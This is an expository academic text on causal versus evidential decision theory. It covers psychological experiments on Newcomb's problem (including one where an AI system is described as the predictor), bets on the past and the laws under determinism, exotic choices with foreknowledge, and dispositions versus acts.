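This result doesn't show that people follow causal decision theory. A participant presumably knows whether she is calm, so buying a plant would tell her nothing new about that, and an evidential decision theorist could also advise her against buying one. The other two experiments are more directly relevant to the theory. Participants in them treated choices and interventions similarly. In the plant example, someone who decided to buy a plant would draw the same conclusions about her own calmness as if a friend had put one in her room.

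In *Causal reasoning in decision making*, Saito and Shimazaki (2010) described situations with a common cause and asked people to estimate probabilities given a deliberately chosen act, given an intervention, and given an observation. The estimates for choices resembled those for interventions, as the theory predicts.

However, these estimates didn't change with the base rate of the common cause, and they should have. A hypnotised cat lover, for example, is 20% likely to be infected if a fifth of the population is, and 60% likely if three fifths are. In a second experiment, which varied the strength of the causal links, participants neglected the common cause. People seem to understand that choosing an act doesn't change its causes, but to forget that those causes still have other effects.

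In most early tests of the theory, experimenters also told participants what caused what. Outside the laboratory, people often have to guess.

### Signs of a healthy heart

The best-known evidence that people don't treat their choices as interventions is older. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of good outcomes but don't cause them. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water, exercise, and then hold it in cold water again. Between the two trials, some students learned that people with a long life expectancy can tolerate more cold after exercise, and the others learned that such people can tolerate less. On the second trial, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had learned was a sign of long life.

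According to the Stanford University News Service, the students heard that there were two types of heart, one better than the other, and that the type affected how people responded to cold after exercise:

life expectancy ← heart type → tolerance

Holding out for another ten seconds has no effect on a person's heart, just as pushing a barometer's needle has no effect on the weather. Someone who saw it that way would have no reason to hold out longer.

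The students' answers afterwards suggest how to reconcile this with Hagmayer and Sloman's results. Most denied trying to change their tolerance, and the few who admitted it were less confident in the diagnosis. Those few apparently understood that a result they had produced on purpose was poor evidence about their hearts. Tversky thought the others could draw the comforting conclusion only by denying their effort to themselves. On this account, the students distinguished interventions from observations, but most misclassified what they had done.

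*Effort denial in self-deception* develops this idea by proposing that people partly believe they chose their action freely and partly believe it was due to factors outside their conscious control. In the first experiment, women changed their tolerance of pain to get good news about the future quality of their skin, but their reports of how hard they had tried changed in the opposite direction.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much more confident someone can become that she has the better heart by persuading herself that she wasn't trying. Suppose that half of all people have the better heart, and that 80% of them last longer in the water on the second trial without trying, compared with 30% of everyone else. If a woman lasts longer without trying, her confidence that she has the better heart should be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If she made herself last longer, it should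 stay at 50%. If she thinks it equally likely that she was trying and that she wasn't, it should be about 61%. If she persuades herself that there is only a 10% chance that she was trying, it rises to about 70%.

She can shift her belief like this only if what she did isn't obvious. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) reports four experiments in which participants learned that speed was a sign of above-average or below-average intelligence, then tracked dots as quickly as they could. They deceived themselves only when the feedback on their performance used vague terms instead of precise values.

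Self-deception may not require a person to know the truth and hide it from herself. Mele (*Real Self-Deception*, 1998) points out that much of the research, including Quattrone and Tversky's, models self-deception on one person deceiving another, which leads to well-known paradoxes. A student who never asked why she kept her arm in the water, for example, wouldn't have had to lie to herself.

### Voting as a sign of how others will vote

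Self-deception is a less convincing explanation of the second study in Quattrone and Tversky's paper, because people almost certainly notice when they have decided to vote. In that study, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about which kind of voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Under one, a student could imagine that by voting she would induce people like her to vote too. Under the other, her vote would be no sign of who would win. Her vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but students who read the first were more likely to say they would vote.

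This looks like evidential reasoning, similar to that of the twin who stays home because his brother will probably do the same. But the students may have confused evidential dependence with causal dependence. Someone who imagines that she can *induce* others to vote is imagining a causal effect, even if there isn't one. The study also recorded only what students said they would do.

Some people have openly treated their deliberate acts as signs. The Stanford report mentions the Calvinists, who believed that God had decided before they were born whether they would be saved. Good works couldn't change that decision, but Calvinists did them as a sign that they were among the chosen. Tversky and Quattrone suggested that a Calvinist might have a stronger motive to behave well than a Catholic, since even one sin would be evidence that he wasn't chosen.

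### Newcomb's problem in experiments

Newcomb's problem should be a better test, because the act is deliberate and is described as having no effect on what the opaque box contains. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the early results. In 1974, 652 readers of *Scientific American* sent in answers after a column on the puzzle, and about 74% chose one box. MacCrimmon and Larson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of the 19 participants took one box. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices, and 65% took one box.

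Shafir and Tversky thought that one-boxers had no good reason for their choice and showed "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if they could affect the prediction without really believing it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) objects that their experiment wasn't a true Newcomb problem. The prediction program didn't exist, the stakes were only about a dollar, and the program's claimed accuracy was 92% for one-boxers but 83% for two-boxers. The unequal accuracy probably matters least, because taking one box still had the higher expected value by Jeffrey's formula. One box held 20 points and the other held 250 or nothing, so taking one box was worth 0.92 × 250 = 230 points and taking both was worth 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5.

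The philosopher Ahmed has raised a different doubt, that participants may have thought the program detected only their initial inclination. If they knew that inclination, their choice would give them no further evidence about the prediction. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that there is little reason to think participants believed this.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* also reports two new experiments, which gave opposite results. In both, a game show offered participants \$1,000, and a machine with a perfect record had already put \$1,000,000 in their bank accounts if it had predicted that they would refuse (the equivalent of one-boxing).

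| Participants | Number | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| Game show, first experiment | 99 | 85% |
| Game show, second experiment | 92 | 34% |

The researchers had changed three things in the second experiment. They added a sentence explaining that the machine used information it had collected before the show. They asked what participants would receive if the machine was wrong, whereas the first experiment had asked only about cases where it was right. They also recruited people through a different website. They think the questions made the most difference, because thinking about a wrong prediction makes it clear that one's choice doesn't affect whether the money is there. Since all three things changed at once, the experiments can't establish this. The researchers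 also excluded about 71% of the people they recruited for each experiment, which was mostly unavoidable because they had to check that participants were paying attention and had understood the puzzle.

They explain one-boxing by saying that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection. If so, many one-boxers are reasoning about interventions, but with the wrong causal graph. The strength of the correlation would have to produce this mistake, since people don't generally think that choosing in itself improves their luck. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choosing, for example between lottery tickets with the same chance of winning, rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted.

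Two-boxers may not be reasoning as causal decision theorists do, either. The game-show researchers asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning, unable to remember what they had chosen, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. Joyce thinks a two-boxer should hope to learn that she took one box, since she would then almost certainly be rich. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken both. They may have thought the question was about which choice they approved of, or they may not have seen their choice as evidence of anything.

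### When the predictor is an AI system

The largest recent experiments used smaller prizes and didn't tell participants how accurate the predictor was. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies with 1,305 people. One box held \$1, and the other held \$3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice and filled the second box accordingly, while others read that a random device had filled it. In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only one box when told about the AI system, compared with 26 of 100 when told about the random device. In the second study, with 601 participants, 42% to 45% took only one box with the AI system and about 15% did with the random device.

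The random device provides a baseline. Neither causal nor evidential decision theory recommends giving up a dollar when the choice has no connection with what is in the box. The people who gave it up had probably misunderstood the task or had some other motive, and the same is presumably true of some of the one-boxers in the AI groups.

Naito and Shirado think that the AI system made more people reason evidentially. Their participants' beliefs only partly support this. With these prizes, Jeffrey's formula favours taking one box only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. In the second study, participants on average expected the AI system to be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, taking one box has an expected value of \$1.86 and taking both has an expected value of \$2.14, so even an evidential decision theorist should take both. Some participants will have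 expected higher accuracy, but one-boxers and two-boxers held similar beliefs about it.

Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers also differ from two-boxers in expecting their actual choice to match the predicted one, while two-boxers think they could still depart from the prediction. Participants' own explanations are consistent with this. One-boxers often mentioned the prediction, while two-boxers more often described their choice as independent of it. However, beliefs about free will and determinism were not associated with what people chose.

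The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In a third study, 303 people considered everyday versions of the problem. In one version, a company had already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere, and they had to decide whether to accept another interview. Across the scenarios, 27% chose the equivalent of one box when an AI system had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

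None of these systems actually predicted people's choices. In the first study, the AI system always "predicted" one-boxing, so everyone found \$3 in the second box and the one-boxers gave up a dollar. In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. When the system always predicted two-boxing, one-boxers got nothing. The share of people who took one box fell over time but was still 31% in the last round, about twice the share who did so with the random device in the second study.

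It may be possible to predict people's choices in a real version of Newcomb's problem. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports predicting participants' decisions with 73% accuracy from how they moved a computer mouse beforehand. But overall accuracy alone doesn't show that a choice is evidence about the prediction. If 73% of people took one box, a program that always predicted one-boxing would be just as accurate.

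### From how people choose to how they should

Even if everyone treated their choices as interventions, they could be wrong to do so. Saito and Shimazaki's participants ignored base rates, which would be a mistake however many people did it. We can judge them by the probability calculus, because both camps in decision theory accept it. There is no agreed standard for Newcomb's problem, so psychologists who call an answer rational or irrational are relying on a philosophical view that their data can't support. Shafir and Tversky saw no grounds for one-boxing, whereas Naito and Shirado decline to call it irrational because evidential reasoning can justify it. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, discussing the cold-water study, thought it could be rational to act either to bring about a good result or to get a sign of one.

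Philosophers sometimes appeal to what most people would say about a case, such as Joe's choice between athletics and academic life. The experiments give them reason to be careful, because a few changes to the game-show experiment reversed the majority's answer, and people may choose an act for reasons that fit neither theory. For example, a one-boxer who thinks her choice affects the money isn't agreeing with evidential decision theory.

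These experiments measure what people believe about their choices, which may differ from how those choices came about, as the students' denials in the cold-water study suggest. So the findings may be less relevant to the dispute between the two camps than they seem, even if Glymour and Meek are right that the camps disagree about what happens when someone decides, and not about norms.

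## Choices that are predicted, determined or foreseen

In everyday decisions, people can treat their choices as interventions without asking what caused them. This is harder when a predictor has foreseen the choice, when the past and the laws of nature determine it, or when the agent has already learned part of the choice's outcome.

### When someone has predicted the choice

The agent in Newcomb's problem has reason to doubt that her choice is an intervention, because the predictor has been right about almost everyone so far. Stern points out that she has no reason to think she is an exception. The players the predictor was right about could also have told themselves that they were choosing independently.

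The predictor's few mistakes don't show that anyone intervened, either, because it may have misread characters that fully determine what people do. Schwarz describes a version of the problem in which all its mistakes have this explanation. The predictor relies on evidence that is an imperfect sign of character, such as a blurry brain scan:

character → choice → outcome

character → evidence → prediction → outcome

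In causal models, an *error term* represents a variable's causes that are not in the graph. It must be probabilistically independent of the variable's other causes. Schwarz explains that this independence makes interventions possible. For example, researchers can pay people to take a drug, and the payment has nothing to do with how much those people care about their health. In Schwarz's version of Newcomb's problem, the evidence has an error term but the choice has none. The agent's character fully determines what she does, so nothing can set her choice independently of her character.

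One can still delete the arrow from character to choice and use Pearl's formula. But nothing that could happen to this agent corresponds to the deletion, so under Glymour and Meek's proposal she has no event to condition on. She also can't tell from the predictor's record whether she is in this position, because the record would look the same if the predictor read characters perfectly and a few people acted out of character.

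Schwarz thinks she is still making a real choice, as robots do. She lacks only libertarian freedom, which requires that earlier causes don't fully determine what one does. Philosophers disagree about whether this idea makes sense.

A two-boxer who relies on interventions can reply that rational norms apply only to genuine choices, so the agent should choose for the case in which she is intervening. This is sometimes sensible. Someone who fears that she may be paralysed can plan as if she can move, because her decision makes no difference if she can't. But the agent in Newcomb's problem will leave with one box or two whether or not she intervenes. If her character leads her to follow the two-boxer's advice, she will probably leave with \$1,000.

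The two-boxer can answer that the opaque box was already empty in that case, so taking both boxes cost her nothing. That may be right, but it is the original argument for two-boxing and has nothing to do with interventions. If the argument works, the two-boxer doesn't need to restrict rational norms to genuine choices.

An agent may also be unsure whether she is intervening. The earlier calculation for such an agent assumed that she was equally sure of it whichever act she chose, but her act can itself be evidence about whether she is intervening. Suppose that 10% of choices are interventions, which go either way equally often, and that everyone else acts in character. Suppose also that 90% of people have a two-boxing character. In 1,000 choices, we should expect these numbers:

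| | Intervened | Acted in character | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Took both boxes | 50 | 810 | 860 |

About 36% of the one-boxers intervened, compared with about 6% of the two-boxers. Before she chooses, the agent should be 10% confident that she will intervene, but she can't use that figure to evaluate both acts. If the predictor reads characters perfectly, 95 of the 140 one-boxers (68%) and 5 of the 860 two-boxers find the million.

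Some acts may override their usual causes only in part. People who try to act against their habits, for example, often weaken the influence of those habits without removing it. Suppose that half of all agents have each character, that the predictor reads characters perfectly, and that careful thought weakens the influence of character until only 60% of people act in character. The opaque box then contains the million for 60% of one-boxers and 40% of two-boxers. By Jeffrey's formula, this gap of 20 percentage points is worth \$200,000, far more than the \$1,000 in the transparent box. The formula favours one-boxing whenever more than 50.05% of people act in character, so even an act that is very nearly an intervention can leave enough correlation to favour one-boxing. A soft intervention doesn't give the agent a reason to ignore the correlation that remains.

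### When the past determines the choice

*Determinism* is the view that the state of the world at any time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If determinism is true, the state of the world before Ann was born already fixed whether she would bet on the coin. This usually makes no difference to a decision table, because Ann doesn't know which past states lead to betting and which don't. But the philosopher Arif Ahmed has devised bets on the past and on the laws of nature for which it does make a difference.

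Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives the following version of the bet on the past. Suppose Ann is certain that determinism is true, and has to choose between raising her arm and keeping it down. Let *P* be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world, together with the actual laws, determined that she would keep her arm down. Her choice decides what she wins or loses on *P*:

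| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | +\$10 | −\$1 |
| Keep arm down | +\$1 | −\$10 |

Raising her arm is \$9 better in both columns. The columns describe yesterday's state and the laws, neither of which she can affect. If her probability for *P* is *p*, causal decision theory gives raising her arm a value of 11*p* − 1 and keeping it down a value of 11*p* − 10.

But Ann can rule out two of the cells. If *P* is true, her arm will stay down, and if *P* is false, she will raise it. So she will lose \$1 if she raises her arm and win \$1 if she keeps it down. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep it down. Kment compares raising it to betting that one is not making that very bet.

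Treating Ann's act as an intervention gives the opposite verdict. The intervention deletes the arrow from the past to her act, so *P* has the same probability whichever act she considers, and raising her arm is worth \$9 more. The same reasoning supports two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where the agent thinks it unlikely that she will take both boxes and find the million. Ann, however, is certain that she won't both raise her arm and win \$10, because she would have to perform an act that the past and the laws had ruled out.

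Kment's main targets are causal theories that use conditionals. On Lewis's account of these conditionals, if Ann had acted differently in a deterministic world, the past would have been almost exactly the same, and a small violation of the actual laws would have led to her different act. Lewis called such a violation a miracle. Ahmed's bet on the laws exploits this. Suppose Ann is 90% confident of a deterministic theory, *L*, which is a law of nature if it is true. She can either assert *L* or deny it, and she wants only to say something true. It seems obvious that she should assert it, but Lewis's account leads to a different answer:

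1. Suppose that if Ann asserted *L*, she would be right.
2. Then *L* and yesterday's state of the world together lead to her asserting *L*.
3. If she denied *L* instead, yesterday's state would still have been the same, so her denial would violate *L*.
4. *L* would then be false, and her denial would be true.

So whenever asserting *L* would be right, denying it would be right too. Denying *L* is therefore at least as good as asserting it, no matter how confident she is that *L* is true.

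Some philosophers avoid miracles by holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary. On this view, if Ann had acted differently, the whole history of the world would have been at least slightly different. This gives the answers Ahmed wants for both bets, but Kment finds another bet that is a problem for the view. It has the same pay-offs as the bet on the past, but *P* now concerns what the laws, whatever they might be, imply about yesterday's state as it actually was. The bet refers to that state even when we imagine a different past, and the view holds the laws fixed whichever act Ann performs, so *P* would have the same truth value either way. The view therefore again ranks raising her arm \$9 higher, although she is still certain to lose if she does it.

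### Considering only acts that the facts allow

Kment thinks that causal decision theorists have held too little fixed. Under his proposed principle of *Fixity*, an agent who is certain of a fact that her decision does not affect should remain certain of it when she supposes that she performs any of her acts. Ann is certain that *P* is false if she raises her arm and true if she doesn't. Determinism guarantees this connection, and her decision doesn't affect it. But when she treats raising her arm as an intervention, she still gives *P* some probability of being true, so she is no longer certain of the connection.

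If determinism is true, however, the facts that her decision doesn't affect are compatible with only one of her acts. Kment's solution is to evaluate each act on the assumption that these facts allow it. Write ◇A for the proposition that they allow act *A*, and *D* for the proposition that they determine whether the agent does *A*. For cases in which the act and the unaffected facts together fix the outcome, his theory implies

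$$U(A) = P(D \mid \Diamond A)\, EU_{\text{Jeffrey}}(A \mid D) + P(\neg D \mid \Diamond A)\, EU_{\text{GH}}(A \mid \neg D).$$

This is a weighted average of Jeffrey's formula and Gibbard and Harper's. An agent should follow evidential decision theory if she is certain that the unaffected facts determine her choice, and causal decision theory if she is certain that they don't. Ann is certain that they do, so raising her arm is worth −\$1 and keeping it down is worth \$1.

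In Newcomb's problem, the theory tells a convinced determinist to take one box, even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. It tells someone who is certain that nothing determines her choice to take both. For people in between, a small suspicion of determinism can be enough to favour one box. Suppose an agent gives *D* a probability of 1%, thinks that she is equally likely to take one box or both, and believes that the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not *D* is true. When she evaluates an act, she sets aside the cases in which the facts rule it out, which are half of the 1%. *D* then has a probability of 0.5 / 99.5, or about 0.5%. The values are

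$$U(\text{one box}) \approx 0.005 \times 990{,}000 + 0.995 \times 500{,}000 \approx 502{,}500,$$

$$U(\text{two boxes}) \approx 0.005 \times 11{,}000 + 0.995 \times 501{,}000 \approx 498{,}500.$$

She should therefore take one box. With these numbers, taking two boxes is better only if her initial probability for *D* is below about 0.2%.

Two-boxers will object that determinism is irrelevant to the choice, since taking both boxes gets the agent \$1,000 more whether or not determinism is true. It also seems odd that two people who agree about the boxes and the predictor should choose differently because they disagree about whether physics is deterministic.

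Kment accepts that his theory conflicts with the usual dominance principle and argues for a restricted version of that principle. Ann's bet gives him some support. Raising her arm dominates keeping it down, so anyone who thinks she should keep it down must already reject dominance reasoning in at least one case where the columns are settled. A two-boxer could accept this but say Newcomb's problem is different, since the agent there doesn't have to be certain that any cell is impossible. On Kment's theory, though, what matters is whether the unaffected facts determine the agent's choice, not whether the predictor could be wrong.

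Two-boxers also appeal to a better-informed adviser. A friend who could see into the opaque box would want the agent to take both boxes, whatever it contained. Kment agrees that an agent should defer to a better-informed version of herself, but he sees no reason to limit how much that version knows about the facts her choice doesn't affect. If determinism is true, someone who knew all those facts would know what the agent was going to do. Kment doubts that such a person could assign any value to an act that the facts ruled out. The two-boxer can reply that the friend who sees only the money already knows everything relevant.

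Kment's theory doesn't always agree with Ahmed's. Kment imagines three blackboards, exactly one of which has a true message on it. Ann's probabilities for the messages are as follows:

| Message | Probability |
|---|---|
| *L* is true, and the past determines that Ann will deny it | 60% |
| *L* is true, and the past determines that Ann will assert it | 10% |
| *L* is false, and the laws leave her choice to chance | 30% |

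To evaluate asserting *L*, Kment sets aside the message on which she can't assert it. The probability that *L* is true is then 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%. To evaluate denying *L*, he sets aside the message on which she can't deny it, and the probability that *L* is false is then 30 / (60 + 30), or 33%. He concludes that she should deny *L*, although she is 70% confident it is true. Her act is no evidence about *L*, so Jeffrey's formula gives asserting it a value of 0.7 and denying it a value of 0.3. Kment finds his verdict plausible on reflection, but many people will probably see it as a reason to doubt his theory.

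### When the agent knows part of the outcome

A choice is *exotic* if the agent has evidence about its outcome when she makes it. In *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern shows that such evidence can create a correlation between an intervention and something it doesn't affect. This happens when the agent learns about a common effect of the two.

He illustrates this with an example that doesn't involve a choice. Fiona has lunch and dinner at restaurants with different suppliers. Normally, learning whether lunch was contaminated would give her no evidence about dinner. But if she wakes up with food poisoning and then learns that lunch was safe, she should become more confident that dinner was contaminated. The food poisoning has two possible causes, and ruling out one makes the other more likely.

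In the birthweight problem, which Stern uses against Glymour and Meek, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Smoking can cause low weight, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous for the baby:

smoking → low weight ← genetic condition

Stern gives no figures. Suppose that the condition has a probability of 10% and always causes low weight, and that a baby without it has a 50% chance of being underweight if the mother smokes and a 10% chance if she doesn't. Here is what we should expect if 1,000 women intervened to smoke and another 1,000 intervened not to:

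| | Underweight, with the condition | Underweight, without it | Normal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 100 | 450 | 450 |
| Do not smoke | 100 | 90 | 810 |

Smoking has no effect on how many babies have the condition. But the woman knows that her baby will be underweight, so she can ignore the last column. If she smokes, the probability of the condition is

$$P(\text{condition} \mid do(\text{smoke}), \text{low weight}) = \frac{100}{100 + 450} \approx 0.18,$$

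and if she doesn't, it is

$$P(\text{condition} \mid do(\text{not smoke}), \text{low weight}) = \frac{100}{100 + 90} \approx 0.53.$$

If the condition lowers utility by 100 and smoking lowers it by 5, the expected utility is about −23 for smoking and about −53 for not smoking. An agent who treats her act as an intervention and conditions on everything she knows should therefore start smoking. Smoking would give her a less worrying explanation of the low weight, but it would not protect her baby from anything.

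A similar pattern occurs in real data. Among underweight babies, those whose mothers smoke have a lower death rate than those whose mothers don't. This doesn't show that smoking protects them, because a baby whose low weight has another cause is often in more danger.

### Crystal balls and broken doors

Hitchcock has proposed a rule for exotic choices that gives the same advice. According to Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge*, the agent starts with the probabilities she would have without any evidence, supposes that she performs the act, and only then conditions on what she has learned. In standard causal decision theory, she first conditions on what she has learned, then asks what her act would bring about. The order matters when she has learned about an effect of her own choice.

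Stern discusses an example by Nevin Climenhaga in which Hitchcock's approach gives an odd result. A burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in a neighbourhood at random and break down its door if he needs to. A woman sees in an infallible crystal ball that her front door will be lying on the ground tomorrow. If she leaves the door alone, the burglar will probably be the one to break it. If she kicks it down herself, that explains what she saw, and her probability of a burglary falls back to 1 in 1,000. So if she supposes the act first and then conditions on the broken door, she will conclude that she should kick it down, provided she minds burglary enough. But kicking it down does nothing to prevent a burglary, because the burglar chooses his house at random and a broken door won't deter him.

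Stern wants an interventionist theory that agrees with causal decision theory in these cases, so he treats the evidence as an intervention too. The pregnant woman should calculate as if something independent of smoking and the genetic condition had set her baby's weight to "low". This deletes both arrows into *low weight*. The probability of the condition is then 10% whether or not she smokes, so she has no reason to smoke. Likewise, the woman with the crystal ball should calculate as if something other than her foot or the burglar had brought the door down.

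The three methods give different probabilities that the baby has the genetic condition. For the standard causal calculation, suppose the woman initially thought she was equally likely to smoke or not. The oracle's news then raises her probability that the baby has the condition to 100 / 370, or 27%, and neither act changes whether the baby has it.

| Method | If she smokes | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
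| Hitchcock's rule | 18% | 53% |
| Standard causal decision theory | 27% | 27% |
| Stern's rule | 10% | 10% |

Stern's rule yields the advice he wants by discarding information. The woman has good reason to be more than 10% confident that she has the condition, since low weight is a sign of it, and he doesn't claim that she should believe otherwise. She uses the 10% figure only to decide what to do. Stern admits that this departs from the usual Bayesian rule, which is to condition on what one has learned, and that the departure may be an argument against causal decision theory.

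His defence is that a genuine choice must be evidentially independent of whatever the agent has evidence about, much as Ramsey held. Treating the act as an intervention ensures this independence in ordinary cases, but not in exotic ones, because there the agent knows something about the effects of her act. Stern later supported the requirement with Chance Indifference, the principle that every option in a genuine choice has the same chance. If smoking and not smoking each start with a chance of 50%, news of the low weight raises the chance of smoking to 550 / 740, or about 74%. Anyone who accepts Chance Indifference should therefore deny that the agent can have such news and still be making a genuine choice.

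The rule is easier to accept in a more ordinary case. Suppose a smoker reads a study that says smoking blackens the lungs, black lungs cause cancer, and a certain gene blackens the lungs but gives some protection against cancer. A scan shows that her lungs are already black, and she knows they will stay that way. The study's model may have no variable for the present state of her lungs, only one for their state after she decides whether to keep smoking. If she conditions on black lungs in that model, not smoking looks like evidence that she has the protective gene. But whether she smokes from now on can't explain why her lungs are already black. Stern points out that treating their future colour as an intervention is therefore the right way to update her beliefs, as well as a way to choose.

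### Knowing what will happen and being unable to change it

Gallow thinks that foreknowledge creates no new problems for causal decision theory. He uses *foreknowledge* to mean knowledge of future events that those events have caused, as when a time traveller reports what she saw. He criticises Hitchcock's rule with a case about Christmas presents. Santa has given a toy to one of two sisters and a lump of coal to the other. One sister has a decorative sticker to put on either present, and an oracle tells her that the present with the sticker will contain the toy. If getting the toy is worth 1 and getting the coal 0, Hitchcock's rule gives a value of 1 to putting the sticker on her own present and 0 to putting it on her sister's.

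If she valued the toy at \$100, she would be willing to pay \$90 for permission to put the sticker on her own present. Someone who could see inside the presents would think she was wasting the money. Gallow concludes that causal decision theorists should treat the sticker as they treat the boxes in Newcomb's problem. Where she puts it determines what she should believe about the presents but does not affect what is in them.

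Gallow also rejects some of Stern's advice. In a simpler version of the smoking case, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells a woman that her lungs will turn black. Stern thinks she may as well enjoy smoking, because her lungs will turn black whatever she does. Gallow replies that she doesn't know this. She knows that they *will* turn black, but they may do so only because she smokes. He also assumes she is very confident that nothing else blackens lungs. If she smokes and dies of cancer, her choice caused her death, and she would have lived if she had chosen differently. If she decides not to smoke, she should suspect that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembered what it said.

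In the terms used for decision tables, the colour of her lungs is known but not settled. Gallow makes a similar point about a pauper who must go into battle tomorrow. Armour would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 90% but would cost his life savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. Buying the armour may be the reason he will survive, so the oracle's prediction doesn't show that he can do without it.

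Suppose that his life is worth 10 to him and his savings are worth 1, and let *b* be his probability that he will buy the armour. Gallow calculates that

$$EU(\text{buy}) = 9 + b, \qquad EU(\text{do not buy}) = 11 - 9b.$$

Buying is better than not buying if *b* is above 0.2 and worse if *b* is below 0.2. If he expects to buy the armour, he should think it will probably save his life, and if he expects to go without it, he should think he would survive anyway and that buying it would waste his money. Gallow considers it a fault in causal decision theory that its advice depends on what the agent expects to do. But this dependence can also arise without an oracle, for example when someone must travel to one of two cities and wants the cake that a reliable predictor left in the city where it expected her to go.

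Stern answers that his rule doesn't cover Gallow's cases, in which the agent is certain that her current choice will cause what she foresees. The rule requires her to consider only the possibility that it will happen for some independent reason, which she has ruled out. She should therefore be certain that she isn't making a genuine choice. The standards of rational choice don't apply to her, and Stern says his approach implies that it doesn't matter what she does.

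This answer is consistent with Stern's view of Newcomb's problem, but it is harder to accept here. The pregnant woman can imagine that something unrelated to smoking will make her baby underweight, so Stern has advice for her. He has none for the woman who believes that only smoking blackens lungs, although she can still put the cigarette down and has more to lose by smoking than anyone else in these examples.

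## Intervening on the act, the disposition or the decision procedure

One-boxers often argue that their choice must be rational because they end up much richer than two-boxers. Suppose that 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group. On average, the one-boxers win \$990,000 and the two-boxers win \$11,000.

David Lewis replied in 1981 that the problem rewards irrationality. As *Intervention* explains the reply, an imperfect world can reward an irrational choice without making it any more rational. Sorting the players by what was in the opaque box gives Lewis some support:

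| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get \$1,000,000 each | 10 people get nothing |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get \$1,001,000 each | 990 people get \$1,000 each |

In both columns, the two-boxers do better by \$1,000. They are poorer as a group because nearly all of them faced an empty box.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) accept that some problems reward bad decision-making. A predictor could give a fortune to everyone who follows the rule "choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet", but that would not make the rule a good one. They think Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor responds only to what people will do, not to how they decide. They call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem.

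A two-boxer can answer that the million depends on predicted behaviour, and that she can't change the prediction by the time she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that fairness is hard to define precisely. For example, a game seems unfair to Ann if it punishes everyone who acts as a copy of her would, even though the outcome depends only on what the players do.

The two-boxer compares two acts while holding the forecast fixed, whereas the one-boxer compares two kinds of people, about whom the predictor makes different forecasts. In a causal graph, these comparisons involve setting different variables.

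### Moving the intervention up the chain

*Intervention* borrows a longer graph from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran (2021), which traces an act back through the agent's plan and character to her physiology. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads her character:

physiology → character → plan → act → outcome

character → prediction → outcome

Suppose again that half of all people have a one-boxing character, that everyone plans and acts in character, and that the predictor reads 99% of characters correctly. The expected winnings then depend on which variable one sets:

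| Variable | Set to one-boxing | Set to two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Act | \$500,000 | \$501,000 |
| Plan | \$500,000 | \$501,000 |
| Character | \$990,000 | \$11,000 |

Setting the act or the plan leaves the agent's character as it was, so the million has a probability of 50% either way. Setting her character deletes the arrow from physiology to character but keeps the one from character to prediction, so the prediction changes too. The values in the last row are the same as those from Jeffrey's formula, but here they measure a causal effect. If the predictor instead asked people about their plans as they came in, and could tell when they were lying, setting the plan would be enough to change the prediction.

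One can also set the character and the act separately. The values are then the same as for an agent who knows her own inclination, so character makes a difference of \$980,000 and the act a difference of \$1,000. The best combination is a one-boxing character and a last-minute switch to two-boxing. But if the predictor is right about 99% of what people actually do, hardly anyone manages this. A person who has long intended to switch doesn't have a one-boxing character in the sense relevant to the prediction.

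### The best disposition and the rational act

A causal decision theorist can agree that it is better to have a one-boxing character. She would accept an offer to be bound to one-boxing before the prediction, because being bound would cause the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with a version of Fisher's smoking case, in which a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. There, the causal decision theorist would refuse to be bound not to smoke, because being bound would not affect whether she has the lesion. They conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters for choice, even though they have the same pay-offs.

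It doesn't follow that she should take one box when nothing binds her. That conclusion requires a further principle, which *Intervention* calls the *unity of rationality*. On this principle, an act is rational if and only if it is rational to plan to do it, to have the character that leads to such plans, and so on. A two-boxer will reject the principle. She can say that she should try to become a one-boxer before the prediction, and that if she succeeds, she will be rich but her choice of one box will still be irrational.

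*Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* also denies that the puzzle calls for a new decision theory. A plan is inconsistent over time if committing to it in advance is best but carrying it out later is not. For example, a parent may do well to threaten to cancel a family holiday if the children misbehave, but not want to cancel it once they have.

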